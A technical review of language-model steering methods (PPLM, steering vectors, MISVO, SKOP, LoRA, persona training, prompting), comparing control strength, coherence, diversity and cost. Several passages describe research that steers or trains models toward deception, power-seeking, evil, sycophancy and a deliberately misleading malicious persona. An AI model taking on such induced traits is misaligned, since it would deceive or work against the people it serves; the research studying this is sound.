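Later tests gave conflicting results on how well PPLM steers. On Krause and colleagues' book openings, PPLM raised human ratings of positivity from 3.18 to 3.53 when the target was positive and lowered them to 2.62 when it was negative. Its classifier was trained on film reviews, but only 2–3% of PPLM's text resembled them, compared with most of the text from Krause and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

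Liu and colleagues found that PPLM had only modest effects on GPT-2 Large. On neutral openings, half of the continuations were positive without steering. Positive steering raised that share to 52.7%, and negative steering lowered it to about 39%. The share of openings that led to toxic text hardly changed (51.8% with PPLM, 52.0% without). Average perplexity rose from 29 to 142 with positive steering and to 182 with negative steering, because a few outputs were extremely strange. They had the resources to run PPLM on only a tenth of the openings.

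The results may conflict because the groups used different settings. Madotto and colleagues found that PPLM lost fluency once the step size and number of updates passed a threshold, and that fewer combinations worked for negative text than for positive. Settings that suit one model may therefore have almost no effect on another, or too strong an effect. Differences in how much each group relied on ranking could also matter, because ranking had a large effect on sentiment in the original experiment.

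PPLM also performed poorly with a large set of styles. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) compared it with fine-tuning a model to follow a style label. Both methods used the same 2.7-billion-parameter dialogue model as a starting point.

| | PPLM | Fine-tuned with style labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentiment | 76.7% | 82.2% |
| Correct style out of 217 | 1.7% | 7.1% |
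| Seconds per response, sentiment | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Training time, sentiment | 0.4 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Training time, 217 styles | 13.5 hours | 9.6 hours |

PPLM's style scores look less poor next to the classifier's accuracy on human-written text, which was only 13%, but they were still close to the 0.5% expected by chance. With 217 styles, PPLM also lost its advantage in training time, although it used much less memory. It could still save time overall for a single attribute and a few outputs, but for anyone generating text regularly, the slow responses would soon take more time than they had saved on training.

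### What replaced it

Methods that adjust next-token probabilities directly, such as GeDi and DExperts, offered stronger control with a fraction of the computation PPLM needs during generation. Another alternative that takes little computation is to find one direction in advance and add it to the activations every time. For many attributes, the simplest replacement is to ask an instruction-tuned model for the desired text.

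Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared plain prompting with four control methods, including FUDGE and DExperts, and found that prompting did better on most tasks. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral was simply asked for positive sentiment, human raters scored its output 8.11 out of 10, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE on the same model. The prompted output was also slightly more fluent. They collected only one output per opening for each method, so the results don't show whether prompting preserves variety.

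Gradients computed during generation are still useful when a prompt can't express the goal precisely. *GradCuit* (2026) uses them to improve reasoning by adjusting a small set of added states at one layer. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector at each position just before the output layer. Its method, MISVO, generates batches of responses to a prompt, adjusts the vectors to favor those with high rewards, and returns the best response it found. Because the vectors act after all the transformer layers, MISVO avoids the compute-intensive backward passes that PPLM runs through them.

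MISVO also has a more carefully designed penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is half the variance of the changes to the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. For small changes, this is close to the KL divergence. Raising every logit equally incurs no penalty because it leaves the softmax output unchanged, but altering the balance between likely tokens incurs a large one.

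On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised MISVO's average reward from 9.31 to 9.60 and cut the KL divergence from 162 to 47.5. A plain penalty on the vectors' length gave a divergence of only 0.92, but its reward of 8.39 was lower than the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 ordinary drafts. Best-of-256 can diverge from the base model by at most 4.5 nats, about a tenth of MISVO's figure. This comparison is rough because Entesari and colleagues measured divergence on text generated by the base model, not the steered one. They also used the same reward model to steer and score the responses, so part of MISVO's gain may reflect that model's quirks instead of better writing.

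## Adding a fixed steering vector to a model's activations

PPLM computes a new change to the activations for every token. A steering vector is instead one fixed list of numbers, computed in advance and added to the activations at every step. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) traces the technique from PPLM to later methods that obtain the vector by comparing examples.

### Making and using the vector

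At each position in a text, a transformer passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. To make a steering vector for cheerfulness, a developer could ask a model the same questions under cheerful and gloomy instructions, and record the residual stream h at one layer each time. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

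v = (average h for cheerful examples) − (average h for gloomy examples).

Suppose h had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2). The steering vector would be their difference, (4, 0). The second entry might reflect the subject of the questions, which is the same for both averages, so it cancels.

During generation, the program changes the residual stream at the chosen layer:

h ← h + mv.

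The steering strength is m, and a negative m pushes away from the attribute. At m = 0.5, an activation of (2, 7) becomes (4, 7).

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made each vector from 200 examples by combining 20 questions with five prompts that encouraged a behaviour and five that did not. Recording the activations required no gradients or training. After that, steering Llama 3.1 8B means adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token, without PPLM's repeated passes through the model.

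### What a vector can store

A steering vector has too few entries to store many training sentences, but it can store one. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find a 768-entry vector that would make it write a particular sentence. When they added the vector in a middle layer at every step, GPT-2 reproduced their test sentences perfectly, including sequences of up to 128 tokens.

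A mean-difference vector is much less likely to encode a specific sentence because it isn't optimised to reproduce one. With 100 examples on each side, each example contributes only 1% of its side's average, so its particular wording has little influence. This only works if the examples are varied, because a phrase that appeared in every positive example would not average out. A steering vector also doesn't remove anything the model memorised in pretraining from its weights.

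### Activations that ordinary text does not produce

A steering vector can still damage the output, because the later layers were trained on activations from real text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under practical assumptions, there is almost surely no prompt that produces the same internal state as steering. The possible prompts correspond to separate points in a continuous space, so even a tiny change will almost always miss all of them. The proof does not show that the steered state is far from an ordinary one or that the next layer will process it badly.

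It matters how far steering moves activations from ordinary ones. Adding a fixed vector moves them in a straight line, so if ordinary activations lie along a curve, steering can take them off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations in a straight line took the model's answer probabilities far from any it normally gives, while following a curve fitted to real activations kept them close. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the further activations are from ordinary ones, the less reliably the later layers decode them. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a second model on ordinary activations and uses it to keep steered activations realistic.

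Part of the vector may also make steering worse. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that standard mean-difference vectors shift behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Steering only along "sharp" directions, where the model's behaviour is most sensitive to small changes, backfired 53–100% of the time, depending on the condition. Removing these directions typically shortened the vector by less than 3% but improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested.

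### How the output changes with strength

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, and personas such as pirates and famous scientists. They added a steering vector for each behaviour at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100. As strength increased, trait expression rose and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths.

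Averaged across all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. If these averages include the high strengths at which the text became incoherent, as the description suggests, they are a poor guide to how much a carefully chosen strength would reduce relevance and coherence.

Attribute scores varied greatly between types of behaviour:

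| Average trait score | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a general disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Llama evidently has that knowledge, since it plays public figures well when prompted, so the vector must be failing to bring it out. But this explanation does not fit all of their results. When they varied the steering strength, personas reached higher peaks than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. They also steered at only one layer, and another might work better for public figures.

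The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). More examples helped. For a vegan persona, vectors made from larger sets worked at higher strengths, probably because averaging removed more of the noise.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the effect of m in a simplified model. Every token belongs to one concept, a single linear map turns activations into logits, and the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly. The logits are then the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant. Because the map is linear, adding mv to the activation adds mM(z) to the logit of token z, where

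M(z) = (average log p(z) after positive contexts) − (average log p(z) after negative contexts).

The steered probabilities are therefore

pₘ(z) ∝ p(z) · exp[m M(z)].

This has the same form as DExperts, with contrasting contexts in place of the expert and anti-expert. Suppose a model is choosing among three words while a vector steers it toward joy:

| Strength m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
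| "fine" (M = 0) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "happy" (M = 2) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| "ecstatic" (M = 3) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Share of joyful words | 10% | 49% | 91% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Effective number of words | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Stronger steering makes a word more likely only while its M is above the current average, and it also raises that average. Only the word with the highest M keeps becoming more likely. The probability of "happy", for example, peaks at a strength of about 1.7 and then falls. The combined probability of the joyful words never falls and follows an S-shaped curve. Beyond a strength of about 2, variety drops with little gain in the attribute, as it does with a large exponent ω.

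Experiments on eleven language models broadly matched these predictions. The probabilities of most of the tokens examined rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The share of responses that a judge model classified as showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

This may explain why Bas and Novak saw an inverted U instead. The theory is about the probability of tokens associated with a concept, while their judge scored whole responses for a character trait. A response that repeats "happiness" has many joyful words but portrays a joyful person poorly. Subramani and colleagues saw similar repetition when they used vector arithmetic to reverse the sentiment of restaurant reviews. At a strength of 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is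 bitter".

The theory also predicts how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text. For small m, its cross-entropy rises by about

½ m² · Var(M),

where the variance is taken over the model's original next-token probabilities and averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to m because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost. In the example, Var(M) is 0.41, so the formula gives a cost of 0.002 nats per token at m = 0.1 and 0.008 at m = 0.2. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the same U shape around zero.

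Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance, which is true if performance means cross-entropy, as it does in their work. Any change to a perfectly trained model's predictions would also raise cross-entropy, even exact conditioning. For example, a model that always writes positive text must predict ordinary text less well. The rise in cross-entropy measures how far steering has moved the model and does not measure the quality of its new output.

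At very high strengths, cross-entropy levels off. Real transformers rescale the activations before computing the logits, so once the added vector mv is much larger than everything else, only its direction matters and the next-token probabilities are the same for every prompt. With steering toward joy at a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise finding the strength at which the output begins to collapse, then searching lower strengths for the one that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

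### Steering a few attention heads

Cross-entropy on ordinary text and other common checks can miss damage to the steered output. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate. A judge model scored the coherence of the responses, which fell faster when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one.

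Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity was not a reliable sign of incoherence either. Scores on a test of following instructions declined only after coherence had collapsed. A developer who checked a steered model on these benchmarks alone could easily choose too high a strength.

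Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene because it mixes the results of every earlier layer, so a vector made from it picks up features unrelated to the persona. They looked for the source of the persona in the attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer and each gather information from earlier tokens. They computed a mean-difference vector for each head and measured how much it contributed to the whole layer's vector.

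In each model, the same three heads in one layer stood out for all six personas. Switching off Qwen's three heads, and then similar heads in two other layers, made the model much worse at playing a persona when prompted to, but switching off random heads did not.

The researchers compared places to steer by the average trait score each could achieve while keeping coherence at 80 or above. They tested each persona in both directions, for 12 comparisons per model. Steering only the three heads scored highest in 11 comparisons for Qwen and nine for Llama. When steering Qwen toward humor, this method scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of a layer.

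The exceptions for Llama came from amplifying the harmful personas. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention layer scored 56.3, while steering the heads scored 38.5. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so finding them may take more work as models grow. The results show that it matters a great deal where the model is steered, but they are only indirect evidence that unrelated features in the residual stream cause the incoherence.

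### Choosing the vectors under a KL cost

MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues, optimises a separate vector for each position in a response, with a penalty that approximates the KL divergence from the base model. If steering changes the logits by δ, the KL divergence for the next token is zero when δ is zero and cannot be negative, so it has no term proportional to δ. The leading term is

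½ Var(δ),

which is the penalty MISVO uses. If we set δ = mM, this is also the cost that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for a fixed vector. Their cross-entropy measures KL in the opposite direction, but the two directions agree for small changes.

A whole response is harder to handle because changing one token changes the text that later tokens depend on. MISVO simplifies the problem by estimating the variances once, using drafts from the unsteered model, and by ignoring how each vector affects the divergence at later positions. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a fixed response length, the resulting error in the penalty's gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size. The approximation is therefore good for small vectors, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is good for large ones.

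In practice, the approximation worked better than directly penalising an estimate of the KL divergence, possibly because estimates of the full gradient are noisy. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it gave a higher average reward (9.60 against 8.49) and a smaller divergence from the base model (47.5 nats against 120).

The main experiments gave every method the same number of drafts. On open-ended prompts, MISVO got higher rewards than best-of-n with all four models. AISP, another method that adjusts activations just before the output layer, beat MISVO on Llama-3-8B (11.07 against 10.80). On programming problems, MISVO raised the share of tests passed from 70.3% to 73.9% with the smallest model and from 73.9% to 76.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model. With Llama, it tied with best-of-n at 73.3%. Entesari and colleagues include that tie in the six settings, out of seven, where they count MISVO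 as having the highest average.

These gains require extra time and memory that a fixed vector avoids. With the smallest model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes for best-of-n. It also has to repeat the optimisation for every new prompt.

### Whether steering narrows the range of outputs

None of these four groups measured in their main experiments whether separate outputs became more alike. Entesari and colleagues report a "diversity" score, but it counts repeated phrases within a single response. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered two OLMo-2 models toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They tested ten steering strengths and four ways of making the vector, with 100 prompts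 for each combination.

Variety across responses was measured by compressing the whole set together, since texts that share phrases can be compressed more. In seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, variety fell as steering strength rose, with average correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Variety within single responses fell less consistently and hardly changed for toxicity and unfaithfulness. Checking only individual responses would therefore have missed much of the loss of variety.

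The experiment generated only one response per prompt, so the scores measure variety across prompts, not among answers to the same prompt. Each correlation for variety across responses is based on only ten steering strengths and shows the direction of the change but not its size. Cutting the texts to a common maximum length only partly corrects for differences in length. The experiment also didn't compare steering with exact conditioning, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowing was excessive.

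Deshpande and colleagues also tested the steered text as training data for classifiers that detect the four behaviours. For three of the behaviours, the best steering settings produced better classifiers than prompted text did, but only 29 of the 112 settings in the main experiment beat prompting. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, settings that expressed the behaviour more strongly tended to produce worse classifiers. A combined score for attribute strength and coherence did not predict the text's usefulness for detecting unfaithfulness (a correlation of −0.05). Adding diversity to the score raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure, which is only weak evidence that diversity made the text more useful.

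Steering methods can also be designed to increase variety. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) argues that a single fixed vector confines a model to a narrow range of behaviour. Its method generates several answers in parallel and, at every step, computes a different vector for each. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) also uses steering to diversify a model's answers. If such methods work, changing activations does not inevitably narrow the output, and the narrowing more likely comes from pushing every response in the same direction.

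## Fine-tuning and inference-time control tested side by side

Fine-tuned and steered models can both lose coherence or variety. The loss might come from changing the weights, or from pushing the model too hard toward the target by any method. To tell which, researchers have to vary the strength of both fine-tuning and steering in the same model. *Why Steering Works* does this by treating the two methods as versions of one formula.

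### One formula for weights and vectors

Much of a transformer's computation takes place in linear layers, which turn an activation h into Wh + b. W is a matrix of weights, and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. With an intervention, the output becomes

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where ΔW and Δb are the changes and m₁ and m₂ are their strengths. Fine-tuning a layer directly changes both W and b. LoRA changes only W, with ΔW = BA. A steering vector changes only b, because adding the vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the bias. Ordinary fine-tuning has a strength of 1, but a developer can also run the fine-tuned model at 0.5 or 2.

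The effect of a weight update depends on the text, while a steering vector adds the same amount to the output whatever the text is. For example, an update that adds twice the first entry of h to the output adds 6 when h is (3, 1) and nothing when h is (0, 1).

### Preference and utility

To measure the effect of strength, *Why Steering Works* uses prompts that each come with two ready-made answers, one with the attribute and one with its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities of P₊ and P₋, then

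preference log-odds = ln(P₊/P₋),

utility log-odds = ln[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the answer with the attribute. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still do the task, whichever attribute it expresses. In this example, the prompt asks for a restaurant review, and the probabilities are much higher than those of real reviews:

| | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering | Positive answer memorized |
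|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₊ | 0.06 | 0.076 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| P₋ | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Preference log-odds | 1.10 | 2.94 | 4.60 | 6.89 |
| Utility log-odds | −2.44 | −2.44 | −4.60 | 3.94 |

Moderate steering moves probability from the negative review to the positive one and leaves their total unchanged. Strong steering raises preference further but lowers the probability of both reviews, so utility falls.

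The last column shows a weakness in the utility formula. A model that writes the same memorized review almost every time gets the highest utility, because the formula counts every other text as a failure, including other good reviews. Utility can therefore rise as diversity falls. Exact conditioning can raise it too. If 20% of the base model's output is positive, it multiplies P₊ by five and raises utility to −0.85.

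*Why Steering Works* also assumes that preference and utility are independent, so that P₊ is the probability of a valid answer times the probability of choosing the attribute. No data could contradict this, because any pair of probabilities can be split into a total and two shares. The assumption that could be wrong is that the total represents competence at the task. That makes little sense for an attribute such as hallucination, which inherently makes an answer worse.

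### Similar curves for all three forms

The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers changed each model at a single layer, using direct weight updates, LoRA or a vector. The attributes were psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

All three forms produced similar curves. As strength moved away from zero, preference changed nearly linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions before levelling off. It sometimes peaked slightly to one side of zero, which the paper attributes to unsteered activations not being quite ideal. A simpler possible explanation is that the base model had not learned these answers, so a small change could make both more likely.

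The paper attributes the falling utility to activations moving too far from their normal range, and a formula based on this idea fits most of the curves with R² above 0.95. This close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the formula has eight adjustable parameters for utility and nine for preference, and the researchers inferred the distance from the curves instead of measuring it.

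The researchers also compared ways of training each form. On AxBench, a judge model scored responses on how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction, and how fluent they were. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores, out of 2.

| Training | Gemma: weights | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: weights | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
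| None (mean difference) | | | 1.06 | | | 1.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

RePS trains on preferences between answers. SPLIT, the paper's own method, trains the model to predict both answers and penalizes it when its preference for the positive one is too small. With SPLIT, the three forms scored almost the same on Gemma, and training a vector instead of taking a mean difference raised its score from 1.06 to 1.65. On Qwen, direct weight updates did worse than vectors under every training method. The test used only 80 prompts, so the smallest differences mean little.

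These results suggest that steering strongly toward a target reduces coherence whether it is done by changing weights or activations. They don't show that the two methods are equally safe in other respects. The weight updates changed only one matrix in one layer, far less than full fine-tuning would, and nobody measured copying or variety.

### How far an activation change can imitate fine-tuning

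For a single linear layer, a weight update is exactly equivalent to a change in activations, because (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) extends the comparison to a model's MLP layers, which combine several matrices with a nonlinear function. For small changes, shifting the input to an MLP layer has an effect of nearly the same form as changing its weights, except for changes to the layer's last matrix. A shift in the input can't generally reproduce those, but a shift in the output can. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the change, so the two methods may no longer have similar effects under strong steering.

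Adila and colleagues therefore steer at the end of each block, after the attention and MLP layers have both added their results to the residual stream. Their adapter makes the change

h ← h + W₂φ(W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices, and φ is either a nonlinear function or leaves its input unchanged. The shift depends on h, so this kind of steering resembles LoRA more than it resembles a fixed vector. It still cannot do everything a weight update can. It acts on the whole residual stream at once, whereas a weight update can change the MLP layer's contribution alone.

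Across six reasoning tasks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters came within 0.2–0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. A version with one fixed vector per layer averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below full fine-tuning to 0.8 above it.

Much of what fine-tuning learns for these tasks therefore fits into a small change to the activations. But the adapters learned from the same labelled answers as the fine-tuned models, so they could also have picked up the same unwanted features. They are also large enough to copy training text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, 0.04% of the parameters is 400,000 numbers. At 2 bits each, roughly the lowest rate that Tan and colleagues measured for LoRA, they could store 800 film reviews of 1,000 bits each. Adila and colleagues measured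 task performance but not diversity or copying.

### A case where steering did better

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, compared LoRA with steering methods, including their own, which they call SKOP. It steers the queries that an attention head compares with the keys of earlier tokens. Adding λr to a query changes the score of a token with key k by

λ(r · k)/√d,

where d is the length of the query. Raising every score equally would have no effect after the softmax, so only differences between keys matter. A steering vector can therefore draw attention away from tokens that the answer depends on. When steered toward power-seeking, for example, a model was asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza delivery with a tip, and it replied that the price of the pizza was missing.

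SKOP identifies the few tokens that normally receive 80% of a head's attention. It finds the main directions that separate these tokens' keys from other tokens' keys, then removes those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). General ability is the average score on tests of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics.

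| Method | Three behaviours, from 1 to 4 | Truthfulness score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6% |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 55.4 | 34.2% |
| Fixed vector in the residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3% |
| Fixed vector in the queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6% |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5% |

SKOP steered better than LoRA and preserved far more general ability. The same was true on Gemma-9B, where general ability was 57.0% without steering, 50.0% with SKOP and 33.9% with LoRA.

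The LoRA baseline was probably weak, though. The tuned model's score on the mathematics test fell from 75% to 29%, which is surprising because LoRA usually preserves earlier skills. Luo and colleagues trained it on small sets of contrasting examples and changed only the query and key matrices. In a separate test, the model's general ability fell steadily as they added training examples. They describe LoRA as a reference point, not an exhaustive test of fine-tuning.

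SKOP also had 4,000 examples of ordinary tasks, which LoRA lacked, to show which attention patterns to protect. A quarter of them came from the same mathematics dataset as the test. That overlap can't explain all of SKOP's advantage, because SKOP still averaged 42.7% when all its examples came from reading comprehension.

The choice of strength put the plain vectors at a disadvantage. For each behaviour, the researchers picked the strength with the highest steering score and reused it on the ability tests. A developer who cared about both steering and ability would probably have chosen a lower strength.

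### A case where fine-tuning did better

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite result with a more elaborate form of fine-tuning. The study used three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and gave each model 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. About ten first-person statements defined each persona.

Training had two stages, both using rank-64 LoRA. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a wide range of prompts in character. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer these answers to its own ordinary ones, with a KL penalty to limit how much it changed. In the second stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trained on them for one epoch. The two stages used about 14 million tokens per persona.

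For comparison, Maiya and colleagues also used prompts and steering vectors to produce the same personas. They had a judge model choose the more coherent of two responses to each of 500 prompts, and discarded judgments that changed when the order of the responses was reversed.

| How often the fine-tuned model won | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Against prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |

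Steered responses were often exaggerated. One sarcastic reply about vaccines broke into long strings of hyphenated words in capitals, while the fine-tuned model made a dry joke about internet research.

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the training answers, so it may have favoured text like its own. The steering could also have been better, since its vectors came from repeated answers to a single request to talk about anything, and the researchers set its strength by hand for each model. They did not measure coherence at matched levels of persona expression.

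The training preserved general ability fairly well. For the two benign personas that Maiya and colleagues tested, the average score over five benchmarks changed by between −2.4 and +1.6 points. It fell by 3 to 10 points for the malicious persona, which they had deliberately trained to give misleading answers. They did not run the steered models on these benchmarks, so the results do not show which approach preserved more ability.

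The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, LoRA also preserved more general ability than a plain residual-stream vector (34.2% against 20.3%), although the vector produced the attributes more strongly. SKOP did better because it protected the model's attention. The personas probably benefited from more data, full answers to ordinary requests, and a penalty for moving too far. Neither study compared fine-tuning and steering when both were done carefully.

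### Prompting as a third option

A prompt can be seen as a form of activation steering that the model performs on itself. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same responses through a model with and without a prompt to display a character trait, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same change at every token.

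They built a steering method that imitates this pattern:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + c) · v.

Here v is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and the trained numbers w and c determine how strongly to apply v at each token. The method was trained to reproduce the activations that successful prompts had caused.

The main test measured the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers adjusted each method's strength until its responses were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared trait scores out of 100. This avoids the problem of averaging over many strengths, as Bas and Novak did in their comparison with prompting.

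| Trait score at the coherence of prompting | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-dependent steering, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
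| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Prompting easily beat steering with the usual mean-difference vector, but steering at every layer could match or beat prompting. Varying the steering from token to token helped a lot when steering a single layer but made little difference when steering every layer. This may be because later layers redistribute the effect of uniform steering to the tokens where it is needed.

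On 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, token-dependent steering at all layers scored 1.12 out of 2, prompting 1.08, LoRA 0.60 and the mean-difference vector 0.32. These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier AxBench table, which covered ten concepts and used different test prompts. On instructions about answer format, two of the four models tested did better with prompting and two with steering. Gemma-2-9B followed these instructions 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered, while Mistral-7B followed them 61.8% of the time when prompted and 69.2% with the best steering method. Combining prompting with steering worked better than prompting alone, reaching 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B.

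### Conditions for a fair comparison

A weakly fine-tuned model will usually look more varied than a strongly steered one, whichever method is better. A fair test must therefore compare them at the same attribute strength or the same KL divergence from the base model. Ideally, it would cover several strengths, including fine-tuned models at strengths below 1.

Attribute strength and KL divergence together show how much further a method has moved the model than the attribute requires. In the worked example, reaching 90% positive output takes at least 1.15 nats. If two methods reach 90%, one at 1.3 nats and the other at 2.0, the first has moved the model 0.15 nats further than necessary and the second 0.85. LoRA, prompting and fixed vectors all give explicit next-token probabilities, so researchers can estimate the divergence from samples.

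The test should also include several outputs per prompt to measure diversity, a comparison with the training text to detect copying, and a separate check of coherence. Both methods should use the same examples, and researchers should put similar effort into choosing settings for each. None of the five studies meets all these conditions.

| Study | How it set strength | Coherence | Diversity | Copying |
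|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Steering Works* | Full curves, but not matched for attribute or KL | Judge scored fluency | No | No |
| Adila and colleagues | Trained for task accuracy | No separate measure | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Highest attribute score | General ability only | No | No |
| Maiya and colleagues | By hand | Judge compared pairs | No | No |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Equal coherence in the persona test | Judge scored responses | No | No |

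Earlier experiments fill only some of the gaps. The DExperts comparison measured variety of wording and the author-style study measured copying, but neither measured both or compared the methods at equal steering strength.

### Running costs

Fine-tuning takes more work at the start and little afterwards. A developer can add a LoRA update to the weights once, so the model generates text as fast as before. Steering with a fixed vector also adds almost no computation, while token-dependent steering and trained adapters need a small extra calculation for each token. Prompting needs no training, but its instructions take up room in the context, and the model must attend to them throughout the response.

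The methods differ much more in the preparation they need. Maiya and colleagues needed millions of tokens of generated text and two rounds of training for every persona, while a mean-difference vector needs only activations from contrasting examples. SKOP also needs examples of ordinary tasks, though about 1,000 gave most of the benefit.

Storage matters mainly to someone who serves many personas. At two bytes per number, each full copy of a 1-billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes. A LoRA update with 0.45% as many numbers takes 9 megabytes. An adapter the size of the one Adila and colleagues used takes 0.8 megabytes, and a single vector with 2,048 entries takes about 4 kilobytes.
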